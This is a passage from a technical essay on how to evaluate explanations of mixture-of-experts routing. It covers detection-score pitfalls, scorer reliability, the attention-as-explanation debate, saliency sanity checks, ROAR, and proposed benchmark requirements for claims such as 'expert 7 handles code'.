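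Token statistics are more useful than this row suggests. Lasy and colleagues also predicted the router's choices token by token, without using a written description. In a middle layer of OLMoE, a full table of token counts reached an F1 of 0.56, against 0.74 for sparse autoencoder features. In layer 4 of gpt-oss-20b, counts of token pairs reached 0.54, against 0.57 for features. Much of the routing in those layers follows the token and its neighbour, and a list of 100 common tokens discards most of that information. In the middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, though, single-token counts reached only 0.30, against 0.73 for features.

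### Where the improvement comes from

RouterInterp differs from a token list in several ways, so Lasy and colleagues also tested intermediate methods on gpt-oss-20b. The table gives averages over five layers.

| Basis of the prediction | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of tokens | 0.299 | – | – |
| List of token pairs | 0.313 | – | – |
| Description written from tokens | 0.352 | – | – |
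| Description written from token pairs | 0.417 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Description written from whole passages | 0.417 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Description written from passages grouped by feature | 0.495 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

(The last row is RouterInterp with a sparser autoencoder than the one behind the main result, which was 0.492.)

Having a language model summarise the evidence helps, especially when the evidence is token pairs. Descriptions based on token pairs are narrow and miss many of the windows in which the expert ran. Descriptions based on whole passages get the same F1, but they are broad and accept many windows in which the expert did not run. Grouping the passages by feature gives the highest precision, and higher recall than token pairs. Lasy and colleagues conclude that the features matter most.

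That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't control for the length of the descriptions. RouterInterp's descriptions get longer and score higher as it uses more features. Going from 25 to 45 features adds about 90 tokens and raises F1 by about 0.03. A longer description can mention more of an expert's uses, whatever method produced it. Paulo and colleagues believe shorter descriptions are generally more useful, but note that current scoring methods ignore length. It would be fairer to compare RouterInterp's descriptions with equally long descriptions of whole passages.

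The written description also loses information. Among the layers tested, the features predicted the router's choices best in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, with an F1 of 0.79, but descriptions made from the same features scored only 0.45. The two tests use different examples, so the gap is approximate. Still, a low detection score can mean that an expert is hard to describe, even if the router's choice of it is easy to predict.

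### Why one method scores both 0.8 and 0.3

Herbst and colleagues report F1 scores above 0.8 for most of the experts they labelled in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. When Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method to OLMoE, the F1 score averaged 0.31. The two tests differ in the choice and balance of examples and in the instructions to the scorer.

Herbst and colleagues used 10 positive and 10 negative examples per expert, so a scorer that always answers yes would get an F1 of 0.67. Suppose a scorer accepts 80% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones. With 10 of each, its F1 is 0.80. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, it accepts 12 positives and 17 negatives, and its F1 falls to 0.55, even though the description and the scorer's accuracy are unchanged.

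Balanced tests are common in work on sparse autoencoder features. Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing descriptions on 100 examples of each kind, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses 50 of each. Balancing a test can change which method scores higher, as well as the size of the scores. The average precision and recall in the table above imply that the scorer accepted about 13% of the negative windows with RouterInterp's descriptions and about 33% with the descriptions written from whole passages. At the same rates in a balanced test, RouterInterp would score about 0.72 and the whole-passage descriptions about 0.76. These estimates are rough because they start from averages over experts, but they suggest that RouterInterp's lead depends on how heavily the test penalises false alarms.

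Lasy and colleagues chose 15% because an average expert in either model receives 12.5% of the tokens. But the examples in their test are windows, and an expert can run many times in one window. If a window had 32 tokens and each went to the expert independently with a probability of 12.5%, the expert would be absent from only 1.4% of windows. Real routing is less independent, so the expert is absent more often than that, but neither test has the natural proportion of positive windows. One way to avoid this problem is to report AUC, the chance that the scorer rates a random positive example above a random negative one, counting ties as half. Always answering yes gives an AUC of 0.5, whatever the proportion of positives.

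Studies also differ in how they choose the scorer's examples. Herbst and colleagues split 2 million tokens into about 62,500 snippets of 32 tokens and kept the 40 in which the expert's contribution norm was highest. The explainer wrote the label from 20 of these, and the scorer's positive examples came from the other 20, so both sets were from the top 0.06% of snippets. The negative examples were snippets chosen for other experts in the layer, which may be easy to reject if they have strong themes of their own. Lasy and colleagues instead counted any window with a token routed to the expert as positive, and drew negatives at random from windows in which the expert never ran.

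Paulo and colleagues had already seen such choices matter for sparse autoencoder features. Descriptions written from the strongest examples were concise and specific, but they failed on examples where the feature was weakly active. A test that uses only the strongest examples can't reveal this failure. In the OLMoE comparison, 19% of the labels made by Herbst and colleagues' method scored zero, so the scorer did not correctly recognise any of those experts' windows. The remaining labels averaged about 0.38.

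Some labels were too narrow even for the easier test. One OLMoE expert in the last layer was labeled "Predicts achievement and overcoming verbs following modal verbs, adverbs, and infinitives". The scorer accepted only 1 of its 10 positive examples and none of the negatives, which gives an F1 of 0.18. Herbst and colleagues attribute this to the explainer's label relying on a few words such as "defeat" and "dominate", while the expert also ran before ordinary verbs like "pull" and "call". The score is far below the 0.67 for always answering yes, even though the label correctly described part of what the expert does. Reporting precision and recall separately would reveal this kind of failure.

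The effect of the scorer's instructions is harder to estimate. Lasy and colleagues warned their scorer against false positives and told it that a shared word or broad topic is not enough for a match. They describe the other prompt as accepting a rough fit. That prompt does require the label to describe the highlighted tokens and not just the topic of the sentence. But it tells the scorer to answer "no" only when the tokens clearly violate the label or are unrelated to it, so doubtful cases probably count as matches. The two teams also used different scoring models.

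The high and low scores are compatible, because Herbst and colleagues' labels seem to describe the passages where an expert contributes most much better than they describe its everyday use. Lasy and colleagues caution that the absolute scores are not directly comparable. Scoring RouterInterp's descriptions on the balanced examples as well would show how much of the difference in scores comes from the test.

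### How reliable is the scorer?

A detection score depends on the model that reads the description. To check their scoring model, Lasy and colleagues compared its judgments with those of human raters on 150 windows, covering 25 experts in one layer of gpt-oss-20b. Two people judged each window independently. They agreed on 80.7% of the windows, and the model agreed with the human raters on 85.7%.

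Since most of the answers could be "no", two raters would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - e}{1 - e},$$

where $a$ is the observed agreement and $e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.49 between the human raters and 0.60 between them and the model. The first value implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 62% of the windows. With so few examples, the difference between the two kappas is not statistically significant. The check supports using the model in place of a human rater for this task. It also shows that people disagree fairly often about whether a passage fits a description.

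Scores also depend on which examples are in the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) used about 250 sparse autoencoder features from each of two language models to measure how much the features' scores change when researchers alter one part of the procedure. Their measure is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, where 1 means each feature keeps its score and values near 0 mean the scores are mostly noise.

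Detection was the most stable of the four scoring methods compared. Rewording the descriptions left it nearly unchanged, with values of 0.82 and 0.93 for the two models, and switching to another explainer gave 0.75 and 0.85. But drawing new examples from the same corpus gave only 0.18 and 0.07, and the ten best-scoring features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another. Even so, one model's average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four corpora.

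If experts behave like these features, the average over a whole layer is much more reliable than the score of any one expert. Herbst and colleagues report a perfect score of 1.0 for the OLMoE expert that closes LaTeX brackets, based on 20 examples. One missed positive would have lowered it to 0.95, and three to 0.82. But experts run far more often than single features, so their scores may be more or less stable than the feature scores van der Ben and colleagues measured.

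### Predicting selection and explaining it

A high detection score shows that a description predicts when the router selects an expert, at least on text like the test text, but the description can still be wrong about the reason. Suppose the router selects an expert for numbered paragraphs, and most of the numbered documents in the corpus are contracts. The description "legal documents" would then score well. Testing it on numbered recipes and unnumbered contracts would expose the mistake, but randomly sampled text might contain very few of either.

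Lasy and colleagues claim that RouterInterp's descriptions capture "why" tokens go to an expert as well as which ones do. Their first step gives some support for this, because it estimates how the routing margin would change without each feature. But the detection score doesn't test that estimate, and the explainer may describe something that merely accompanies the feature. A more direct test would remove the injury feature from the model's state at the word "bruised" and check whether the router still selects the expert.

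Detection scores also don't measure what an expert does once it runs, and a selected expert can return almost nothing. Paulo and colleagues found that a feature's effect can be clear even when its trigger is not. One feature in the language model Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates the feature has no simple description.

A separate intervention score measures a feature's effect on the model's output. The experimenter changes the feature while the model writes, and a second model judges how much more likely the feature's description seems given the changed text than given the normal text. The features that were hardest to describe by their inputs tended to do slightly better on this score. An expert with a low detection score might likewise have a clear effect on the output.

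### Tests with human readers

Detection scoring usually uses a model in place of a human reader, so it can't show whether people learn anything from the explanation. Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of how well 81 descriptions fitted passages of text. The rank correlation was 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing, a variant in which the scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked. People therefore tend to give higher ratings to descriptions that score well, but these ratings don't show whether people can use the descriptions.

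Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict how a model would behave on new inputs and measured whether explanations improved their predictions. They tested five kinds of explanation on text and tables of data, and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME, a method that estimates how much each part of an input influenced the model's prediction, helped with tables. Explanations based on prototypes, or typical examples, helped people predict how the model would respond to an altered input. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones were helpful.

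That last result is a warning about routing plots, since a reader may find a plot enlightening but predict no better after seeing it. But none of the five methods was a routing plot, so the experiment doesn't show how well such plots would do. The human raters in Lasy and colleagues' study did work with routing data, but they compared passages with written descriptions to check the scoring model.

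A study of routing plots would also have to specify what readers should predict. Someone who learns from a plot that an expert runs on almost every date might correctly predict that it will run on the dates in a new text, but have no idea whether the model will get those dates right.

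## Why is there no agreed benchmark, and what would one have to test?

Anyone who wanted to test routing plots on readers would have to design the test from scratch. Scardapane and colleagues recommended the plots in 2024 but noted that the field lacked principled benchmarks for analysing them, and researchers were still devising their own tests in 2026. The same labelling method could therefore do well in its developers' test and badly in another team's, with no shared standard for deciding which test a good label should pass.

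### Obstacles to a standard test

A benchmark normally compares an answer with one known to be correct, but nobody knows what each expert is for. Training rewards the whole model for predicting text and doesn't assign roles to individual experts. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes the same difficulty for heat maps of images. Researchers use these maps to estimate which pixels matter to a network's output because they don't already know.

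An expert's job may also depend on how many experts the designers chose. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, prove that a router with enough experts can approximate any bounded continuous function, even if each expert returns a fixed number whatever the input. Suppose such a model must reproduce $y = x$ between 0 and 1, running one expert at a time. With four experts, it can stay within 1/8 of the right answer by giving each expert a quarter of the range. With five, each expert gets a fifth of the range, so all the boundaries move. The second expert in the four-expert model handles 0.25 to 0.50, but the function behaves the same way on both sides of 0.25. A category such as "legal language" might likewise exist in a model with 64 experts but not in one with 128.

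A single plot can also support several different claims. Suppose a chart shows that expert 7 received 60% of the code tokens but only 12.5% of all tokens. A reader might conclude that the router detects code, that expert 7 helps to predict code, or that the model couldn't write code without expert 7. Checking whether the router detects code requires testing it on other text that is formatted like code, while checking whether the expert helps requires intervening on the expert. Benchmark designers therefore need to know which claim is being made before they can decide what evidence to require.

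The results also depend on the researcher's choices, such as the corpus, layer, threshold and text length. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier studies of specialisation used benchmark inputs of under 100 or 200 tokens, while their own experiments included reasoning chains of several thousand. A benchmark that fixed all these settings would make results comparable, but a plot that passed it might be reliable only at those settings.

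The number of experts is another obstacle. The small model that Ternovtsii and Bilak studied has 8,192. At five minutes each, one person would need about 683 hours, or 17 working weeks, to inspect them all. Scardapane and colleagues suggest that language models could help. These models can certainly write labels faster than people can, but someone then has to decide how to score the labels.

Finally, many of these plots were made for purposes other than explanation. Developers mostly use them to find duplicate experts, and they can test for duplicates without knowing what any expert does. Wang and colleagues report that the DeepSeek-V3 team removed the model's most-used experts and measured how much its performance dropped, reasoning that a large drop means little redundancy. Engineers with such a test have little need for one that checks whether "legal language" is the right label for an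 expert.

### Would another training run produce the same experts?

Expert numbers are arbitrary. If an engineer swaps experts 3 and 7 together with their router vectors, the model's outputs don't change, but "expert 7" now refers to a different sub-network. A second training run may therefore put its code expert, if it has one, at any number. A layer of eight experts can be numbered in 40,320 ways.

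Researchers can work around this by pairing experts across two runs according to how similar their usage is on the same text. But every expert gets a partner this way, even if it has little in common with any expert in the other run. Researchers therefore have to compare the pairs' similarity with a null baseline, such as the similarity of pairs from two models with frozen random routers.

Matching also can't help if the second run divides the work differently. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, analyse when data determine the individual experts at all. They assume that a true mixture of $k$ experts generated $n$ observations, and study how accurately a fitted mixture recovers each expert, apart from its number. The error in the fitted model's overall distribution of outputs shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, however similar the experts are.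 The bound on the error for individual experts has an extra factor:

$$\text{expert error} \lesssim \Delta^{-(2m-2)}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average difference between the outputs of the two most similar experts, and $m$ is the number of experts that we must tell apart at once from the data. If all the experts run on every input, $m$ is $k$, or the size of the largest cluster if the experts form well-separated clusters. If the router selects $K$ of them, $m$ is $K$. The table shows how the bound for eight experts changes when $\Delta$ is halved and everything else stays the same.

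| Experts running on each input | Factor by which the bound grows |
|---|---|
| All eight | 16,384 |
| All eight, in clusters of at most three | 16 |
| Two | 4 |
| One | 1 |

Running fewer experts thus helps, but the guarantee for two active experts covers only the inputs on which an expert runs, excludes rare combinations of experts, and may require matching experts differently in different regions of the input. It therefore doesn't guarantee that "expert 7" is the same expert across all inputs. With one active expert, the theory guarantees recovery of the function the selected expert computes on each input, but recovering every expert as a whole also requires further conditions.

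A model can fit the data well without recovering the experts that produced them. If two experts run together and give similar outputs, changes in one can partly cancel changes in the other. This happens more easily in a language model, because the layer adds the experts' weighted outputs. With weights of one half, two experts that return 4 and 6 produce 5, as do two experts that both return 5. In the statistical model, each observation comes from a single expert, so enough data could reveal separate groups around 4 and 6.

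These are upper bounds, so the true error may grow more slowly as experts become more similar. Nguyen and colleagues also assume that the number of experts is known, that the noise has a simple known form, and that the fitted model has the same structure as the true one. As He and colleagues observe, such assumptions suit large models poorly because these models have far more parameters, their data did not come from a true mixture of experts, and training may not find the best fit.

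Anyone with a trained model can run each expert separately, so they don't need to infer it from data. The theory matters for a benchmark because it gives no reason to expect two training runs to produce the same experts when the experts are similar to one another. A claim about expert 7 is therefore only about one trained model until other runs reproduce it.

### The dispute over attention weights

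Attention weights led to a similar argument in 2019. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with one attention layer that takes a weighted average of the words' states. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They ran three tests:

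- They ranked the words in each text by attention weight, and compared this with a ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average agreement was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the task and class. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before attention, it was between 0.48 and 0.84.
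- They shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times and recorded the typical change in the prediction, which was often very small.
- They searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the predicted probabilities by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and often found them.

In a negative film review, the model put most of its attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace found other attention weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same prediction. A reader would explain the prediction differently depending on which heat map they saw. The medical records of patients with diabetes were an exception. They contain a few highly indicative words, and changing the attention did change the prediction.

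Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the conclusion drawn from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, and that the existence of another doesn't make it false.

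They proposed four tests of their own. In one, they made all the attention weights equal. This lowered the F1 score on a news classification task only from 0.964 to 0.960, so they dropped that task, since attention can hardly explain a prediction that doesn't depend on it. In another, they trained eight models from different random starts to see how much attention weights normally vary.

They then trained an adversary, a second model with the same predictions as the original but different attention, by minimising

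$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

The first term measures how much the predictions of the adversary $a$ differ from those of the original $b$, the second rewards attention weights that differ from the original's, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Such adversaries existed for all four remaining tasks, but their attention weights were less extreme than those found separately for each text.

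In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this network too. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
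| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were much better guides than the adversary's on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained attention contains meaningful information about the words, but they advised caution to anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation.

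Later results are mixed. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports a failed attempt to train the same kind of adversary for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a method that trains a model to put little attention on certain words while still relying on them. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention agrees well with other importance measures, and still concluded from experiments with people that attention can't be used as an explanation. However, they measured trust and reliance, not faithfulness.

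Most of these tests have a counterpart for routing. Swapping the selected experts for others, as Yoon and colleagues did, resembles shuffling attention weights. Using a random router corresponds to setting the attention weights equal. If a model does just as well with a random router, that model is a poor test case for explanations of routing. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, because finding another set of experts that gives the same answer doesn't show that the selected set didn't contribute to that answer.

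A useful addition would be an adversary, a second router trained to keep the model's outputs the same while selecting different experts as often as possible. The experts would have to stay fixed, since otherwise the adversary could succeed just by renumbering them. If a very different router worked equally well, each router's log would still be accurate for its own model, but the experts could divide the work in more than one way and produce the same outputs.

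### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two checks for heat maps of images. One replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output back. The other trains a network on images whose labels are shuffled, so that it has to memorise them. If a heat map looks the same after either change, it can't explain what the original network learned.

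Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed. Their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the maps were similar when signs were ignored. When signs were included, the similarity fell to about zero almost immediately.

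Passing the randomisation check is weak evidence that a map is right, because a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong about what matters. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so some of the change in a map could be noise. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the check on a transformer and takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", which is more than the check can show.

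A routing log passes the weight check automatically, because randomising the router's weights changes which experts it selects. Testing the interpretation would be more informative. Someone who takes a domain chart as evidence that the router learned to recognise subjects should draw the same chart for a model trained with a frozen random router. If that chart shows equally strong differences between domains, the original chart doesn't support the conclusion, even if the log was accurate.

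Shuffling labels also gives a null baseline that takes little compute. Suppose expert 7 receives 40% of the tokens in 20 code files and 10% of those in 20 prose documents, a difference of 30 percentage points. A researcher can randomly reassign the "code" and "prose" labels among the 40 documents a thousand times and recompute the difference each time. If it never exceeds 12 points, chance is unlikely to explain the original 30. The researcher has to shuffle the labels of whole documents rather than individual tokens, because tokens within a document resemble each other and so aren't independent evidence. This baseline tests whether routing differs between the two sets, but not whether code is the reason.

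The shuffled-label check suits early-exit image classifiers. If the same images exit early in a network that has memorised random labels, the exit layer can't depend on how hard the real category is to recognise. It might instead depend on contrast or a plain background.

### Removing parts and training again

When a test deletes the supposedly important part of an input and measures the loss of accuracy, the network may fail only because it has never seen damaged inputs. Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). In every training and test image, it replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest with the average colour. It then trains new networks on the altered images and compares their loss of accuracy with the loss when the replaced pixels are chosen at random.

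Retraining greatly reduces the accuracy a network loses when pixels are removed. An image classifier had 76.7% accuracy on intact ImageNet photographs. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on the damaged images reached 63.5%. Hooker and colleagues found that gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation identified important pixels no better than random selection. Only certain methods that combine many noisy estimates did clearly better.

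The test was validated on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones at the top, and removed in that order. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, so the ranking wrongly looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless features were gone.

ROAR has limits, some of which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. The retrained network isn't the one that produced the heat map, and if two features carry the same information, removing one doesn't lower accuracy after retraining. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR measures importance for a model's overall accuracy, not for individual predictions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that its own method scored slightly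 below two methods with smoother heat maps, and that smoothing its maps closed most of the gap, so the score depends partly on the shape of the highlighted area.

ROAR is well suited to masks of image patches. A researcher could train new networks that receive only the kept patches from the first layer onwards, and compare them with networks that receive random patches or a central circle. This would also rule out leakage from the dropped patches.

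Removing a part and retraining the model is a poor test for experts. Suppose expert 7 handles all the code in a trained model. If a researcher removes it and trains the model again, another expert can learn to do the same work, and accuracy on code may not fall. The test would then show that the design doesn't need a 64th expert, but not what expert 7 did in the original model. Retraining the model without its last layers raises the same problem for early exit, because the remaining layers can learn to do more. Retraining also takes too much computation for large language models. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 modified image datasets.

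Unfamiliar input, which ROAR addresses by retraining the model, is also a problem when ablating experts. Removing a matched expert for comparison controls for this with less compute than retraining, and it keeps the original model.

### Models with a known answer

The artificial data in the ROAR study suggest a way around the missing ground truth, which is to build a model with a known mechanism and check whether an explanation matches it. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which component performs each step. InterpBench (2024) instead trains small transformers to carry out a known algorithm in chosen components, which makes their weights more realistic.

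For routing, the most useful planted models would separate the inputs an expert receives from the computation it performs. The table describes four models that researchers could build to test the claim that expert 7 handles code.

| What the researchers plant | Expert 7's share of code tokens | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| Code goes to expert 7, and its output helps to predict code | High | Yes |
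| Code goes to expert 7, but its output is always zero | High | No |
| All indented text goes to expert 7, including most code | High | No, it handles indented text |
| Code goes to expert 7 or expert 8 at random, and both help | About half | Only in part |

A usage chart could look the same for the first three models. Any method that uses only the chart would then have to produce the same result for all three, and that result would be wrong for at least one. This argument doesn't require a real model.

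Some existing methods could help to build such models. Rewriting an expert's output direction, as Ternovtsii and Bilak did, can plant a known output. MixtureKit's experts come from models already trained on known kinds of text, but this origin is a less certain ground truth because further training can change what each expert does.

To test early-exit plots, researchers could use puzzles whose difficulty they control. A puzzle such as "A is B, B is C, C is red; what colour is A?" needs a known number of look-ups, which they could vary while keeping the length and vocabulary constant. If tokens that need six look-ups exit no later than tokens that need one, the exit layer isn't measuring this kind of difficulty. Later exits would be less conclusive, because a network may learn a shortcut or perform several look-ups in one layer.

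Two shared benchmark suites from 2025 show how a field can pool such tests. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores methods for locating the parts of a model that perform a task, and SAEBench scores sparse autoencoders on several measures. Both initially used ordinary transformers, so a routing benchmark would need to supply its own expert-routed or early-exit models unless later versions of these suites have added them.

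The experts in a planted model have clearly defined functions, while a real expert may process inputs as unrelated as C++ directives and spices. A method can therefore succeed on a planted model and still fail on a real one. If it fails on the planted model, though, it is unlikely to be reliable on a real one.

### Six requirements

The following list is a synthesis of the tests above and in earlier sections, not a published standard. A benchmark for routing plots would need:

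- **A stated claim for each plot.** The claim should name the model and layer, and specify whether it concerns what the router selects, what the expert does, or what the model needs.
- **A null baseline.** This could come from shuffled document labels, a frozen random router, or the same statistic for the other experts.
- **Models with planted specialisation.** Some should contain no specialisation at all, so that false alarms count against a method.
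- **Interventions.** Removing the expert should have a different effect from removing another expert that ran on the same tokens and contributed as much.
- **Repeated training runs.** These show whether a pattern belongs to one model or to the way such models are trained.
- **Held-out corpora.** These should break the usual links between the supposed speciality and formatting, vocabulary or source.

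These requirements don't set pass marks. Jain and Wallace admit that deciding how strongly attention should correlate with other measures to count as reliable is subjective, and any pass mark here would be subjective too. Publishing the baselines beside the scores would at least let readers apply their own standard.

### Testing "expert 7 handles code"

The sentence is too vague to test. Here is a testable version: "In layer 10 of this model, the router selects expert 7 more often on code than on other text, because the text is code, and the expert's output improves the model's predictions of code." The table shows the evidence that would count for and against it.

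| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled document labels | The real difference in usage exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones | Shuffling often gives a difference as large |
| Unfamiliar code | The expert also runs often on languages missing from the original corpus | It runs often only on Python |
| Misleading formatting | It runs often on code squeezed onto one line, but not on indented poems | It follows the indentation |
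| Removal | Code suffers more than prose, by a wider margin than with a matched expert | Code and prose suffer about equally, or the matched expert has the same effect |
| Generated text | The pattern holds while the model writes code | It appears only while the model reads |

The formatting test matters because *Mixtral of Experts* found that indentation always went to the same experts. For the removal test, suppose that removing expert 7 raises the prediction error by 12% on code and 1% on prose, while removing the matched expert raises it by 3% on code and 1% on prose. The increase is 11 points larger on code than on prose for expert 7, but only 2 points larger for the matched expert, which supports the claim. If both removals raised the error by 12% on code and 11% on prose, the test would show only that the layer works badly with an expert missing.

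A claim can pass some of these tests and fail others. If the usage difference is real and holds up in the formatting test, but removing expert 7 has no special effect on code, the researcher can still say that the router tends to send code to expert 7. The researcher could not say that expert 7 "handles" code, at least until someone had checked whether another expert takes over when it is removed.

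Repeated training runs test a broader claim, that models of this kind develop a code expert. If other runs produce no code expert, that wouldn't refute the claim about expert 7 in this model. The highest code share among 64 experts will look impressive in any run, so to count a run as a pass, the researcher should pick the candidate expert using one half of the corpus and measure its code share on the other half.

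Researchers can use planted models to test the method, but not the claim. If the expert whose output is always zero passes the procedure in the table, researchers shouldn't trust the procedure when expert 7 passes.

### Different plots for different purposes

One could reasonably object that a single benchmark is the wrong aim, because people use these plots for different purposes. An engineer who uses a usage chart to find duplicate experts needs to know whether removing one makes the model worse. Someone deciding which experts to keep in fast memory needs to know which will run next, not why. Security researchers, as Wang and colleagues mention, treat routing records as a possible leak, because the pattern of selected experts can reveal what a user typed. For them, the right score is how much of the text an attacker can reconstruct. None of these people needs a correct label for expert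 7, and a plot could serve them all well while scoring badly as an explanation.

The attention debate supports the objection to some extent. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether the user wants a plausible or a faithful one. A single overall score would hide that difference, and developers might optimise the score by sacrificing whatever it didn't measure.

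But the objection counts more against a single score than against shared tests. Researchers with different purposes could still use the same models, corpora and null baselines, and report separate results for selection, effect and necessity. A chart may have been drawn to check load balancing, but a paper that also uses it to make claims about what the experts have learned needs evidence for those claims.
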